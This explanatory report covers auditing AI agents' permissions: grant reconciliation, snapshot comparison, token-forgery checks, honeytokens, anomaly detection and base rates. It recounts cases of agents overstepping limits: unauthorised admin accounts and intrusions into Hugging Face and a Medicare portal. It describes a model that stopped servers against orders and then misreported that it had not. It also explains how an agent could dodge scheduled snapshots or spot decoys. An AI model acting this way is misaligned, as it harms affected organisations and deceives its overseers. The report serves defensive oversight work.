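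Matching is harder when one agent delegates to another. Suppose the sales agent passes its export of Welsh customers to a reporting agent. The database logs `reporting-agent`, while the grant names `sales-agent`, so the basic query reports an ungranted use. To find the grant, the program has to trace the reporting agent's token back through the server's records of token exchanges. Under the rules Xu and colleagues propose, a delegation may reduce the scope, the number of uses or the time allowed, but cannot change the approved action. It also uses up or reserves part of the original allowance, so two agents can't both use the same part of it.

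The program should therefore check that no delegation step widened the scope or extended the expiry, and count all the agents' uses against the original grant. After someone revokes that grant, any use of a token delegated from it is ungranted. Many organisations won't have the records for these checks, because existing audit systems don't consistently represent who delegated to whom, according to an IETF draft on auditing agents. If a token exchange is missing from the log, a reviewer can't conclude that the use was ungranted, because the missing record might connect it to a valid grant.

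### Approvals that come too late

The condition on `approved_at` excludes approvals given after the action, but it is easy to leave out of a query. *The Agent Knew* (2026) describes a test in which the model Muse-Glimmer managed simulated cloud systems under a policy that required approval before high-impact actions. The model stopped a group of servers it had been told not to stop, and asked for permission only afterwards. When the request was denied, it reported that it had not stopped them. A program that checked only whether a request existed would have passed this action. If the request had been approved, a program that checked for an approval but ignored its time would have passed it too.

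Kekatos and colleagues found that the timing of permission makes a large difference in STAC, a collection of 483 recorded attacks in which each step looks harmless. A strict search found a user giving permission in 39 of the conversations, but the user gave it before the harmful step in only 3 of them.

Late approvals still deserve their own list, separate from uses that nobody approved at all.

### A month of 10,000 actions

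Suppose an organisation's agents perform 10,000 privileged actions in March. The figures below are invented.

| Result of reconciliation | Uses | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| The token identifier leads to a covering grant | 9,600 | Covered |
| A search by scope finds a covering grant | 250 | Covered, on weaker evidence |
| The server lost its grant log for that hour | 60 | Undecidable |
| People and an agent share the account | 20 | Undecidable |
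| The agent acted after the grant expired | 40 | Violation |
| The arguments were outside the grant | 20 | Violation |
| The agent had no grant for the action | 10 | Violation |

After both rounds of matching, 150 uses remain. The organisation can prove that 70 of them are violations, but a lost log prevents it from proving the other 80. It should report both numbers and investigate the lost log as a fault. Reporting all 150 as violations would accuse agents without enough proof. If it reported only the 70, losing a log would reduce the number of reported violations, which would give an agent or team with something to hide a reason to lose one.

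A lost hour can also affect the results for later actions, because a grant issued in that hour might cover them and a revocation might have ended grants that still appear to be in force. In this example, the server lost the last hour of March, and the 60 uses were the only privileged actions in it. The 70 violations all came earlier, so nothing in the missing log could have authorised them. If the server had lost an hour on 10 March instead, a reviewer would have to consider, for each later violation, whether a grant from that hour could still have been in force.

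Violations make up at least 0.7% of the recorded uses. If all 80 undecidable uses were also violations, the share would be 1.5%, and if every match by scope were wrong as well, it would be 4%. The organisation can narrow this range by logging token identifiers on the systems where the 250 uses matched by scope took place. These percentages exclude actions that no log recorded.

### Three verdicts on a claim

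Organisations usually want to make a claim about all their agents' actions, such as "a person approves every external email". *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, the source of the policy P-7 example, sets out how to check such a claim. Zhao requires four things before anyone looks at the evidence:

- the policy and its version;
- the actions and period the claim covers;
- the records needed, who writes each one, and whether the auditor can obtain them;
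- the rule for reaching a verdict.

The firm's statement about external email specifies none of these. Zhao rewrites it as a claim that every external email with an attachment that the agent sent in March met version 3 of P-7. The new statement is narrower because it leaves out emails without attachments and allows one approval to cover a batch.

The claim is contradicted if the records show that at least one email violated the policy. If the violation is a missing grant, the grant log must be complete for the period in which someone could have issued that grant. The claim is supported if there is evidence that the records captured every relevant email and that each one complied. Otherwise the claim is undecidable, and the auditor must name the record that would have settled it.

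Zhao then works through five states of the evidence, some of which have come up in earlier sections.

| State | Evidence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| A | Only the agent's configuration, which lets it email any address and includes an approval step | The March claim is undecidable |
| B | For email tx-19, the agent's log, the grant log and the mail gateway agree on the recipient and attachment, and Alvarez approved the grant before sending | This email complied |
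| C | The gateway logged email tx-23 to a press address; the agent logged a click on "confirm", but the complete grant log has no grant | This email violated P-7, which contradicts the March claim |
| D | For email tx-31, the agent's entry has no grant number, and the server lost its log for that hour | This email is undecidable |
| E | The gateway logged four emails from the agent's account, and the agent's signed log contains three; no grant matches the fourth | The fourth email is undecidable |

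In state A, the configuration shows that the agent could have emailed anyone, but not what it sent. The evidence in state B covers only one email, so the auditor would have to match each of the other March deliveries before calling the claim supported.

States C, D and E all lack a recorded grant, but only state C is a violation. In state D the lost log might have contained the grant, and in state E the agent may not have sent the email.

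### What the proofs establish

Zhao's proofs extend the argument about logged confirmations to a whole month. If two histories of March would leave the same records, but the claim is true in only one, anyone with only those records must call the claim undecidable.

A single email can show that an agent acted without a grant. If the gateway recorded the agent's email to the press address, the agent sent it. If the grant log is complete and contains no grant for that email, no grant existed. Together, these records establish a violation, regardless of any evidence about other emails.

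The agent's own log cannot show that every use of a permission had a grant. Suppose an agent logs every email it sends with a grant, but also sends one without a grant and leaves it out. The log is then identical to the one it would have produced if it had never sent that email, so nobody who reads only the log can tell the two cases apart. This is true however long the log is, and signing or chaining the log doesn't change it.

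For the organisation with 10,000 actions, any one of the 70 violations contradicts the claim that every privileged action had a grant. Without those 70, the claim would still be undecidable because of the other 80. Even if all 10,000 had matched, the organisation would need evidence that the use records included every privileged action. Comparing the agent's log with an independent log in both directions, as Dai and colleagues did, can provide some of that evidence, but only for actions that had to pass through the independent system.

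These results depend on a model of who can be trusted. Zhao assumes that:

- the agent and the team that runs it may leave out an action but never record one that didn't happen;
- independent systems, such as the mail gateway, accurately record what passes through them, and the agent and its team cannot alter those records;
- an approval recorded for a signed-in account came from the account's holder;
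- a log described as complete contains every event of its kind for the period.

Each assumption can fail. Dai and colleagues made a harness record events that never happened. If a harness recorded an email that was never sent, the agent's log could show a violation that didn't occur, so it is safer to take the use from the independent log. If the agent controls the user's browser, an approval recorded under the user's account may be the agent's. The assumption of completeness matters most to the verdict in state C, because a single missing grant record would make a compliant email look like a violation.

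Zhao says that nobody has tested the method. The only measurements come from CatchBench, a benchmark for finding excessive permissions in agent configurations. The proofs follow from the assumptions, so they don't depend on an experiment, but nobody knows how often auditors would reach the right verdict with real logs or how long each check would take.

### Inferring a reason when grant records are poor

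Some organisations, such as hospitals, have detailed records of use but hardly any of grants. Hospital staff change departments often, and a doctor who can't open a record may be unable to treat the patient, so hospitals give many people access and look for misuse afterwards. Fabbri and LeFevre (2011), in *Explanation-Based Auditing*, proposed inferring the reason for each access from other data the hospital already holds.

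If Dr Dave opened Alice's record, the reason may be in the appointments table, which shows that Alice had an appointment with him. An explanation in this sense is a chain of database entries that connects the patient to the person who opened the record. An appointment with some other doctor would not be enough, unless further data connected that doctor to Dr Dave. Fabbri and LeFevre write each type of explanation as a query, called a template, which can explain many accesses at once. For an AI agent that handles customer support, a template might look like this:

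```sql
SELECT u.use_id
FROM uses u
JOIN tickets t ON t.customer = u.customer
WHERE t.assigned_to = u.agent
  AND t.opened_at <= u.time;
```

The query returns each read of a customer's record where the agent had a ticket from that customer. The organisation would then examine the reads that no template explains.

Fabbri and LeFevre tested the method on a week of logs from the University of Michigan Health System, with about 4.5 million accesses by 12,000 users to the records of 124,000 patients. Their program could find common templates automatically, which an administrator would then review. It also grouped staff who tended to open the same patients' records, because appointments named the doctor but not the nurses who worked with the doctor. With these groups, the templates explained over 94% of the accesses on the seventh day.

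Most of that figure comes from a rule that treats a user's earlier access to a record as an explanation for later ones. When Fabbri and LeFevre counted only each user's first access to a patient's record, their basic templates for appointments, visits and documents explained about 11%. Adding the staff groups and data on laboratory tests, medication and radiology raised this to 73% on the seventh day. An organisation shouldn't apply the repeat-access rule to agents, because one ungranted read would then explain every later read of the same record.

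The method can also explain an access that had no proper reason. To measure this, Fabbri and LeFevre created a fake log the same size as the real one by pairing users and patients at random. They combined the two logs and calculated what share of the explained accesses were real. With the staff groups and the first set of data, the share was above 90%. It fell to 66% when they added the other medical data, so about one in three explained accesses was a random pairing.

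Random pairs are probably an easy test. A staff member who looks up a colleague or neighbour has not chosen a patient at random, and the hospital's data may connect the staff member and the patient for other reasons. An agent following planted instructions is also likely to look at records close to its normal work.

The unexplained accesses may have been proper. Many came from departments whose work the data didn't fully record, such as anaesthesiology and a nursing team that helps with drips across the hospital. At the average daily rate, leaving even 6% of accesses unexplained would mean examining almost 39,000 a day.

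Kekatos and colleagues tested a similar idea on AI agents. Their rule accepted a bank transfer if the payee had already appeared in the account's data, instead of flagging every transfer. This reduced false alarms on benign banking runs from 44% to 24%, but the share of successful attacks it flagged also fell, from 79.2% to 70%. When an attacker planted a single line that made them look like a known payee, the rule accepted 94% of the transfers it would otherwise have flagged. The researchers then counted a payee as known only if the name appeared in the result of a lookup the agent had made. None of the planted lines worked after that, although an attacker who controlled the lookup tool could still succeed.

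A true reason can make an action plausible without showing that anyone entitled to approve it had considered it. For example, a support agent may read a customer's record because she has an open ticket, even if the organisation has decided that agents must not read records containing medical information. An agent that can open tickets can also create its own explanation. Reconciliation should therefore leave an explained use marked as unmatched, with the inferred reason beside it, so that investigators can start with uses that have no inferred reason.

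An organisation can turn a good template into a standing grant. If a manager with the authority to grant access decides that the support agent may read the record of any customer whose ticket it is handling, the template becomes the scope of the grant. The grant should start on the day of that decision, because no one had approved the agent's earlier reads, even though there was a reason for them.

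## Finding permissions acquired outside the approval process

A silent acquisition occurs when an agent gains a permission without a request passing through the approval process. Reconciliation starts from something an agent did, so it can't find a silent acquisition until the agent uses the permission. If the sales agent gains access to the payroll table this way on Monday and first reads it on Thursday, the organisation has three days to remove the access before the agent reads anyone's salary. Finding the access in that time requires a separate search of the systems that hold permissions. The most reliable searches compare two records instead of judging whether behaviour looks suspicious.

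### Comparing two snapshots of permissions

A snapshot lists everything an agent can do at one moment. It should come from the systems that enforce access, not from the agent's configuration. To compare two snapshots, a program takes the permissions the agent has now, removes those it had before, and removes those that a grant now in force covers. Nothing should remain:

```
(P_now \ P_before) \ G_now = ∅
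```

For the sales agent, two snapshots taken a day apart might give this:

| Permission | Monday, 02:00 | Tuesday, 02:00 | Grant in force on Tuesday |
|---|---|---|---|
| Export customers in Wales | Yes | Yes | g-6012 |
| Read table `orders` | Yes | Yes | None; it expired at noon on Monday |
| Read table `invoices` | No | Yes | g-6040 |
| Read table `payroll` | No | Yes | None |
| Write to folder `exports`, through the account `sales-sync` | No | Yes | None |

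Three permissions are new on Tuesday. Grant g-6040 covers the invoices, which leaves payroll and the `exports` folder for someone to explain.

A list of rights attached directly to the agent's account would miss the access it gained on Monday, when somebody put its whole group, `sales-tools`, inside `finance-readers`. The list would also miss the write access, which belongs to `sales-sync`, an account the agent created. The snapshot therefore has to follow every group membership and role, and include any account that the agent created or holds a credential for.

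The overnight comparison misses the `orders` table because the agent could read it on both days. Subtracting only the grants, `P_now \ G_now`, finds it, but also lists the rest of the agent's excess permission, which may run to thousands of entries in an organisation that has only just begun to record grants. The overnight comparison produces a list short enough for one person to clear every morning while others work through the backlog.

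Brief access can fall between snapshots. If the agent makes itself a database administrator at 14:10 and reverses the change at 14:25, the snapshots before and after won't show it. If the timing is unrelated to the schedule, a daily snapshot has about a 1% chance of falling within those 15 minutes, and an hourly one has a 25% chance. An agent that can read the schedule can avoid every snapshot on it, so it helps to take some at random times.

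A password that an agent finds in a file doesn't appear in a snapshot of the agent's permissions either. The database's permission tables show what the account `reporting` can read, but not who knows its password. The organisation can find some of these passwords by running a secret scanner, a program that searches files for credentials, on the folders each agent can read. It then updates the agent's snapshot to include everything those credentials give access to.

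### New accounts, keys and roles without a request

Identity providers and cloud control logs usually record each new account, key and role change when it happens. A program can check each event against the grant log and list those with no earlier request for the same account and right. This would find the 15 minutes as an administrator, because both changes leave an entry. The program can also raise an alert within minutes, possibly before the agent uses the new right.

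Many of the results will be innocent. An administrator may have fixed something at night without opening a ticket, and some cloud services create accounts for their own use when a customer switches on a feature. Exempting changes made by trusted automation would remove some of these results, but it is risky if an agent can edit the automation. If an organisation's deployment system assigns roles from a settings file, the program should trace each role change to the edit of that file and to the person who approved the edit.

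The list of events also misses rights that change without anyone's role changing. If someone widens the role `analyst`, everyone who has it gains access, so the program needs to monitor role definitions too. Permission changes may not appear in any central log if they affect applications that keep their own list of users or documents that anyone with a link can open. A snapshot can still reveal these changes if it includes permissions from those applications.

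### Tokens the authorization server never issued

A valid signature on a token shows that whoever made it had the signing key, but not that the authorization server issued it. Microsoft (2023) reported that a group it calls Storm-0558 acquired one of the company's signing keys and used forged tokens to read email at about 25 organisations, beginning on 15 May 2023. Microsoft started investigating on 16 June, after a customer reported a problem. According to the security company Duo, a US federal agency had noticed suspicious activity in its own log of opened mailbox items. The attackers were people, but an agent that could read a signing key could forge tokens in the same way.

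The US government's Cyber Safety Review Board (2024) blamed a cascade of security failures at Microsoft. Among the measures that could have helped, ISACA's *Unlocking Lessons Learned From the 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* lists alerts for tokens that don't conform to the company's own method of generating them. A careful forger might copy that method. It is harder to forge an entry in the issuer's own records, so a program should check whether the issuer recorded each token that anyone presents:

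```sql
SELECT u.use_id
FROM uses u
LEFT JOIN issued_tokens t ON t.token_id = u.token_id
WHERE u.token_id IS NOT NULL
  AND t.token_id IS NULL;
```

The query returns each use of a token whose identifier the authorization server never recorded. MITRE's *Detection Strategy for Forged SAML Tokens* (2025) applies the same idea to SAML, an older standard that lets one system confirm a user's identity to another. It recommends looking for sign-ins with a valid signature but no earlier authentication event, and for cloud roles that someone took up without a matching entry at the identity provider.

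Microsoft's current products record enough to run such a check. According to Microsoft's guide to tracing identity activity, every access token from Entra, its identity service, contains a unique identifier. This identifier appears in the sign-in logs and in the logs for email, shared files, Teams and Graph, the interface through which programs reach Microsoft's services. The guide includes a query that uses the identifier to join Graph activity to sign-ins. The query is intended for tracing what a user or session did, but activity without a matching sign-in is also worth investigating.

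Using that query to find forgeries would require care. It combines five sign-in logs, including those for people, programs and automatic renewals, and omitting any one would make genuine tokens look forged. It also searches only the last four days of both activity and sign-ins. A token issued just before that period and used just after it began would appear never to have been issued, so the sign-in search has to start earlier than the activity search by at least the longest token lifetime. Some email log entries, such as those that summarise several events or come from background processes, lack the identifier. A missing identifier leaves open whether the token was forged and isn't evidence that it was.

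Someone who can sign tokens can also give a forged token the identifier of a real one. The program should therefore also compare the token's agent, intended service, issue time and expiry with the issuer's record. A stolen but genuine token would still pass, as would one that the server issued properly but the agent used for something else. API keys and passwords don't get a new issuance record for each session, so the closest check is whether the credential in use is on the list of approved credentials.

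### Credentials used by someone else

For each credential, the organisation can record which agent it belongs to, which machine that agent runs on and which client program it uses. If the finance agent's key is then used from the coding agent's machine, the coding agent has probably found it. This check helps detect the use of credentials found in files, which the snapshot and the issuance check both miss, but only after the agent has tried the credential.

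Tokens bound to a cryptographic key make the check more exact. Under DPoP, an IETF standard for such tokens, a service should refuse a genuine token that arrives without proof that the sender holds the key. The refusal is a good alert because it suggests that somebody has copied the token. Silverlock notes that the proof covers the web address and the type of request but not the request's body or the tool's arguments, so somebody could alter those without invalidating the proof.

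Location is a weaker sign of unapproved access. MITRE suggests flagging a token that is used from different places within a short time, but an agent hosted in the cloud may move between data centres while it works, so the check can flag legitimate use. It also misses an agent that shares a machine with the credential's proper holder, such as one started from an administrator's terminal.

### Decoy credentials

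A decoy credential, or honeytoken, is a key or password that gives no access to anything and that no task needs. The organisation leaves it where an agent might look and sets an alert for any attempt to use it. *PHANTOM (2026)*, which proposes software for generating decoys, treats any interaction with one as an unambiguous policy violation.

A coding agent may read a decoy credential because it reads every file in a folder, without meaning to use what it finds. An agent assigned to search for leaked passwords may properly test whether they work. The alert should therefore depend on an attempt to sign in with the decoy, and the organisation should tell the people who run security tests where the decoys are. Reads of the decoy are worth logging separately because they show which agents come across credentials during ordinary work.

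A decoy credential can still raise an alert after it leaves the organisation. In the case TechRadar reported, an assistant read a configuration file full of credentials and sent the contents to an external AI service. A decoy in that file would not have raised an alert when the assistant read it, but it would have if someone who later obtained the contents had tried to log in with it.

A decoy credential only catches an agent that tries to use it. If a file contains four real credentials and one decoy, and an agent tries one at random, the decoy catches it one time in five. An agent that can recognise the decoy will avoid it. *PHANTOM* gives the example of a cloud key with a default region and a generic user name, which a skilled attacker would spot because real credentials reflect the organisation that uses them. Secret scanners can look for similar statistical differences. A good decoy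 therefore follows local naming habits and sits beside credentials that agents encounter. If no agent uses the decoy, that is only weak evidence that agents haven't used the real credentials.

### Baselines of normal behaviour

All these checks look for a particular event, such as a new role or an unknown token. Anomaly detection instead flags whatever is unusual for a given user or program. Axelsson, in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), contrasts this with signature detection, which looks for behaviour described in advance. An anomaly detector can in principle find a method nobody has thought of, and it can also flag misuse of permissions that an agent properly holds.

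A program builds a baseline for an agent by recording which tools the agent calls, which resources it accesses, how much data it moves and when. The program then scores new actions by how rare they were during the baseline period. This would suit Silverlock's nightly finance agent well, because its work hardly varies. A third ledger, a new database account or a run at noon would stand out.

A coding agent has no such routine. It might repair a test on Monday, move a database on Tuesday and replace expired keys on Wednesday. Most of its database calls on Tuesday would be new, and replacing keys on Wednesday would look much like collecting credentials. A threshold loose enough to raise no alarms on these three days would also miss many permissions acquired without approval, while a strict one would raise alarms every day. Changing the model or adding a tool can also suddenly change how the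 agent behaves, even if it is doing the same work.

Silverlock goes further and treats each task as a separate agent for access purposes, so a harness's work on one task provides no relevant history for another. But his tasks come from predefined templates, so an organisation could keep one baseline per template and compare tonight's reconciliation only with earlier ones for the same template. This works if a template describes repeated work, but a template for "fix whatever bug is assigned" would have the same problem as the coding agent.

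An attacker can also train the detector. Axelsson warns that a system may learn to treat an illegitimate activity as normal if it is repeated, and Silverlock makes the same point about forbidden actions. Even without an attacker, if the agent was already using an ungranted key while the program built the baseline, the baseline includes that use. Building the baseline only from uses that reconciliation matched to a grant avoids most of this problem.

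Anomaly detection may also be too slow to prevent harm. Silverlock notes that an agent can read a table and send it to an outside address before a control tuned to human speed has finished sampling. A late alert would still help an investigator.

Detection still needs a good baseline when a language model reads the logs. *Benchmarking and Exploring the Capabilities of LLMs for Attack Investigations (2026)* tested models on system logs and found that they flagged many harmless activities as possible attacks, apparently because of unusual object names and high volumes of activity. Agents often produce both in ordinary work, for example when a coding agent creates hundreds of temporary files. When the models correctly identified an attack, their explanations were fairly accurate, so the models may be more useful for describing an alert than for deciding whether to raise one.

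### Rules over sequences, and AIRGuard's ledger

A rule that looks for a sequence of events can detect when an agent acquires a permission through ordinary steps. For example, an agent reads a file containing a password, and ten minutes later an account it has never used before signs in from the same machine. Both events are common, but the sequence is worth investigating when the agent has no recorded grant for that account.

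*AIRGuard* (Qin, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) uses such rules in a program that checks an agent's actions before they run. The program first translates each tool call into a common form that lists the capability, the target, the expected effect and the source that prompted the call. It then compares the call with the agent's authority, which has an issuer, a holder, a scope and an expiry. The issuer cannot be a web page or a tool's output, so a downloaded document may suggest running a script but cannot give the agent the right to run it. Authority for a single step may be narrower than the task's authority but cannot exceed it.

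AIRGuard adds every action to a running ledger, along with the authority behind it, how far AIRGuard trusts its source and target, the estimated risk, the decision and the observed effect. Blocked attempts stay in the ledger as well. After each entry, AIRGuard recalculates the risk of the whole sequence and applies stricter control if it fits a known pattern:

- the agent reads a secret and then sends data over the network;
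- it writes a script and then runs it;
- it changes a configuration and then sets something up to keep running;
- it adds a hidden recipient and then sends the email.

Each pattern also matches some legitimate work. For example, a deployment script reads a secret and contacts a server every time it runs, so the patterns are safest when combined with the check on authority.

Qin and colleagues tested AIRGuard on two benchmarks. AgentTrap has 91 attacks and 50 benign tasks. Many of the attacks come through skills, which are packages of instructions and scripts that an agent loads. DTAP-150 has 100 malicious tasks and 50 benign ones in areas such as finance, law and telecommunications.

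| Benchmark and model | Attacks that succeeded, without and with AIRGuard | Benign tasks completed, without and with AIRGuard |
|---|---|---|
| AgentTrap, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20.9%, 3.3% | 88%, 84% |
| AgentTrap, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 36.3%, 5.5% | 88%, 84% |
| AgentTrap, GPT-5.4-mini | 13.2%, 8.8% | 94%, 90% |
| AgentTrap, GPT-5.3-codex | 63.7%, 9.9% | 94%, 94% |
| DTAP-150, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 18%, 6% | 94%, 76% |
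| DTAP-150, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 7%, 1% | 90%, 72% |
| DTAP-150, GPT-5.4-mini | 22%, 4% | 86%, 75% |
| DTAP-150, GPT-5.3-codex | 27%, 3% | 90%, 78% |

AIRGuard prevented most of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded in seven of the eight settings. On DTAP-150, it also reduced the completion rate for legitimate work by 11 to 18 percentage points, which would be hard to accept in an office. Putting the same policy in GPT-5.4-mini's prompt without enforcing it only reduced attack success on DTAP-150 from 22% to 17%.

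Qin and colleagues didn't test the guard with the ledger switched off, so these results don't show how much the sequence rules contributed. Of the 17 attacks that still succeeded with the two GPT models on AgentTrap, 11 got through because AIRGuard failed to recognise the decisive step as part of an attack. The benchmarks measure only whether an attack succeeded, so they don't show whether the ledger would help someone find an acquired permission a week later. The ledger seems well suited to that, since each entry pairs an action with the authority behind it, but it doesn't record actions inside a tool server or on any other path the guard can't observe.

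Sequence rules often give little warning. When Kekatos and colleagues replayed their approval rules on 1,931 successful attacks against GPT-4o, a rule fired before the final harmful call in 52.4% of them. In another 17.7%, a rule fired only at that call, and in the rest no rule fired. Early warnings typically came one tool call ahead, which is enough time for software to block the call but not for a person to read an alert.

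### Why most alarms are false when true cases are rare

A detector that classifies most actions correctly can still raise mostly false alarms. Axelsson made this argument about intrusion detection in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (1999) and in a longer article in 2000. He imagined a small installation that produced 1,000,000 audit records a day, of which 20 came from intrusions.

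Suppose an organisation's agents perform 1,000,000 actions, of which 20 use a permission that the agent acquired silently. A detector flags 90% of the true cases and 0.5% of the other actions. With *n* true cases, *m* other actions, a detection rate *d* and a false alarm rate *f*, the share of alarms that are real is:

```
n × d / (n × d + m × f)
```

The organisation could run the detector on every action, or only on the uses that reconciliation failed to match. Suppose 5,000 uses are unmatched, including all 20 true cases.

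| | All actions | Unmatched uses only |
|---|---|---|
| Actions examined | 1,000,000 | 5,000 |
| True cases | 20 | 20 |
| Real alarms | 18 | 18 |
| False alarms | About 5,000 | About 25 |
| Share of alarms that are real | 18 in 5,018, or 0.4% | 18 in 43, or 42% |

The detector is the same in both columns. Reconciliation removed 995,000 actions that had grants, and those actions had caused nearly all the false alarms.

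Improving the detection rate would barely help with the full million, because even if the detector caught all 20 cases, only 20 of about 5,020 alarms would be real. Axelsson calculated that with perfect detection and a false alarm rate of 1 in 100,000, about two-thirds of alarms would be real. When he compared published tests from the 1990s with that false alarm rate, the anomaly detectors' rates were far too high, but a few of the other systems came close. Those systems are long out of date, but the calculation still applies.

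Recent detectors for agents don't reach that level either. *StepShield (2026)* reports that a language model acting as judge caught 95.4% of rogue agent runs and wrongly flagged 5.6% of the others. Since 8.1% of the runs in the test were rogue, about 60% of its alarms were real. A detector based on fixed patterns caught 86% but flagged 78% of the harmless runs, so only about 9% of its alarms were real. Rogue runs are probably much rarer in normal use, which would make a larger share of the alarms false. If the judge's rates applied to single actions and 20 in a million were true cases, about 1 alarm in 2,900 would be real. If the judge checked only the 5,000 unmatched uses, about 1 alarm in 16 would be real.

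Small tests can't show that a detector is good enough. Shah and Kathrotia ran fixed checks on 240 constructed runs, using logs that included approvals. The checks caught 91.7% of the 120 faulty runs and flagged none of the 120 benign ones. This is encouraging, but a detector that wrongly flags 2.5% of benign runs would still have about a one in twenty chance of flagging none of 120. Over a million benign runs, it would produce about 25,000 false alarms.

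It is less clear how many false alarms people will tolerate. Axelsson found no experiments on this in computer security, but he cites studies of plant operators suggesting that most would lose faith in a system if half its alarms were false. By that measure, 25 false alarms out of 43 is too many. The comparison is a little harsh, though, because somebody has to explain those 25 unmatched uses anyway. The organisation should use the detector to decide which unmatched uses to investigate first, but not to dismiss the rest, because it failed to flag two of the 20 true cases.

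The detector probably makes mistakes at a higher rate on unmatched uses than on all actions, but the figure of 18 in 43 also assumes that the two rates are the same. Unmatched uses include late approvals, shared accounts and work at odd hours, which look unusual even when harmless. If the false alarm rate among them were 5%, the detector would raise 249 false alarms, and only 18 of its 267 alarms would be real.

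More seriously, some true cases may not be among the unmatched uses. An agent could deceive an approver into issuing a grant by citing a ticket it wrote itself, and its later actions would match that grant. A use could also match a standing grant that is too broad, or an unrelated grant that a search by scope happens to find. If 8 of the 20 cases had a matching grant for one of these reasons, the detector would never examine those 8 and would find about 11 of the other 12.

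Running the detector on the 995,000 matched actions to find those 8 would produce almost 5,000 false alarms. Examining the grants would be more practical, because one grant usually covers many actions. A program can list the grants whose only supporting ticket came from the agent, those that someone approved within seconds, and those that gave an agent a kind of access it had never had before. A person can then ask each approver whether they knew what they were approving.

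## Investigating a use that no grant explains

Suppose nobody acted on the snapshot that listed the sales agent's new access to the payroll table, and on Thursday at 11:20 the database logs the agent reading 640 rows of salaries. Reconciliation finds no grant that covers the read. An investigator has to work out who did it, whether somebody approved it without leaving a record, and how the agent got access. Meanwhile, someone has to decide whether the agent may keep working.

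Four incidents that became public in 2026 give some idea of how such investigations go. The agents in all four were under test or in training, without the safeguards that the public versions of the models have, so the incidents are poor evidence of how often an office agent would do the same. But the organisations involved published dates, which makes the incidents much better evidence about detection.

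### OpenAI and Hugging Face: eight weeks of signals

In July, OpenAI was testing models on ExploitGym, a benchmark of skill at exploiting software flaws, when its agents got into the production systems of Hugging Face. OpenAI later published a dated account of what its staff saw:

- Around 26 May, an internal team saw an agent exchanging messages with other agents through a service meant for distributing software packages. The team also saw internet access that the rules disallowed.
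- On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert about a port sweep, in which a program tries many network ports to find out which ones answer. Responders traced the sweep to an ExploitGym run, and the on-call staff advised that the run didn't have to stop.
- On 5 July, after the agents' traffic had brought the package service down, responders found a lasting user account that nobody had authorised, along with other signs of an administrator-level compromise. They took the service offline, kept its storage and revoked the agents' credentials.
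- On 7 July, OpenAI resumed its cyber evaluations. Six minutes after midnight UTC, agents were reaching the internet again.
- On 16 July, Hugging Face announced that it had suffered an intrusion. OpenAI got in touch the next day, as a customer, to ask whether the attack had affected its data.
- On 19 July, a monitoring tool flagged unusual identity-related calls by roles that belonged to the package service.
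- On 20 July, responders removed 22 administrator accounts that models had created. They also found Hugging Face credentials among files they had preserved, and contacted the company, which had already replaced two of them.

OpenAI learned from that last exchange that its own agents were behind the intrusion. The company asked for credentials to be revoked and was told that they already had been, because of the attack. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) describes the exchange, drawing on a talk OpenAI gave at a security conference.

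OpenAI concedes that, with hindsight, some of the early signals could have triggered an earlier response. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports more bluntly that the company missed, and failed to act on, several warnings. The alert of 27 June supports Axios' account. The tool worked and the responders identified the source, so a better detector would have made no difference. The responders lacked a rule about when to stop the activity. OpenAI now expects staff who receive a severe alert to pause the activity unless they can conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

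Judging by the dates, a routine comparison of accounts with grants would probably also have helped. Agents created two accounts with administrator rights on the evening of 26 June, and responders opened an incident nearly nine days later. A daily snapshot of the package service's administrators would probably have listed both accounts the next morning, assuming the agents didn't use their new rights to hide them.

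OpenAI makes a stronger claim for a different remedy, saying that the system it now uses to monitor models' written reasoning would have paged its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That may well be right, but the company built or expanded this monitoring with the incident in mind, and a known incident is easier to recognise than a new one.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) credits an anomaly detector that uses a language model to sort security signals. The detector flagged the intrusion by correlating several signals, none of which revealed it alone. However, noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* reports a finding from the company's later analysis that several security layers had produced signals during the attack, but nothing raised their priority and nobody put them together while it was running.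 The intrusion took place over a weekend, and Hugging Face has since changed its alerting so that a serious signal reaches a responder within minutes on any day.

### The Medicare portal

The Australian case ran much more slowly. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs it from emails and text messages that a minister tabled in parliament. An OpenAI agent researching medical spending retrieved non-public data from the Medicare statistics portal around 4 or 5 a.m. on 19 June, eastern Australian time, which was still 18 June in the United States.

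Services Australia, which runs the portal, didn't notice the access. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said an investigation would examine why government systems had failed to detect it (Cyprus Mail, *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal*, 2026). Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that OpenAI found the access only in a review of past activity that it began after the Hugging Face incident. The review covered billions of evaluation and training runs, and OpenAI's security team had documented the access by 12 August.

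OpenAI emailed Services Australia on 10 September. The message went to an address for security tips from the public. Staff saw it almost 36 hours later, during a daily check, and confirmed the vulnerability on 15 September.

The email came 83 days after the access. Finding the access took at most 54 of those days, and OpenAI took at least 29 more to tell the owner. Better detection could have shortened only the time it took to find the access.

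### UK AISI and Anthropic

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) contained its incident within an hour of the alert, but some of the agents' activity had already gone unnoticed for up to three days. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) dates the activity to between 25 and 28 July, and the alert about traffic through Tor came on the morning of 28 July. AISI says that its general security monitoring caught the traffic after the fact, and that monitoring built to watch the evaluation as it ran could have flagged or blocked the behaviour sooner.

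AISI then reviewed all 122 runs and found 19 actions outside the scope of the test, in 10 of them. This took some judgment, because AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons, which cites the institute's technical report, nobody had explicitly told them what they were prohibited from doing with it. Creating false identities to deceive a software maintainer is plainly outside any reasonable scope, but a milder action, such as opening an account on a public site to download a tool, would have been hard to classify without a written grant.

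Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review prompted by OpenAI's disclosure. The review began on 23 July, two days after that disclosure, and covered 141,006 evaluation runs. By the next day, Anthropic had identified three incidents, across six runs, in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. The earliest incident dated from April. Anthropic notified the organisations on 27 July, and neither of the two it reached had detected anything.

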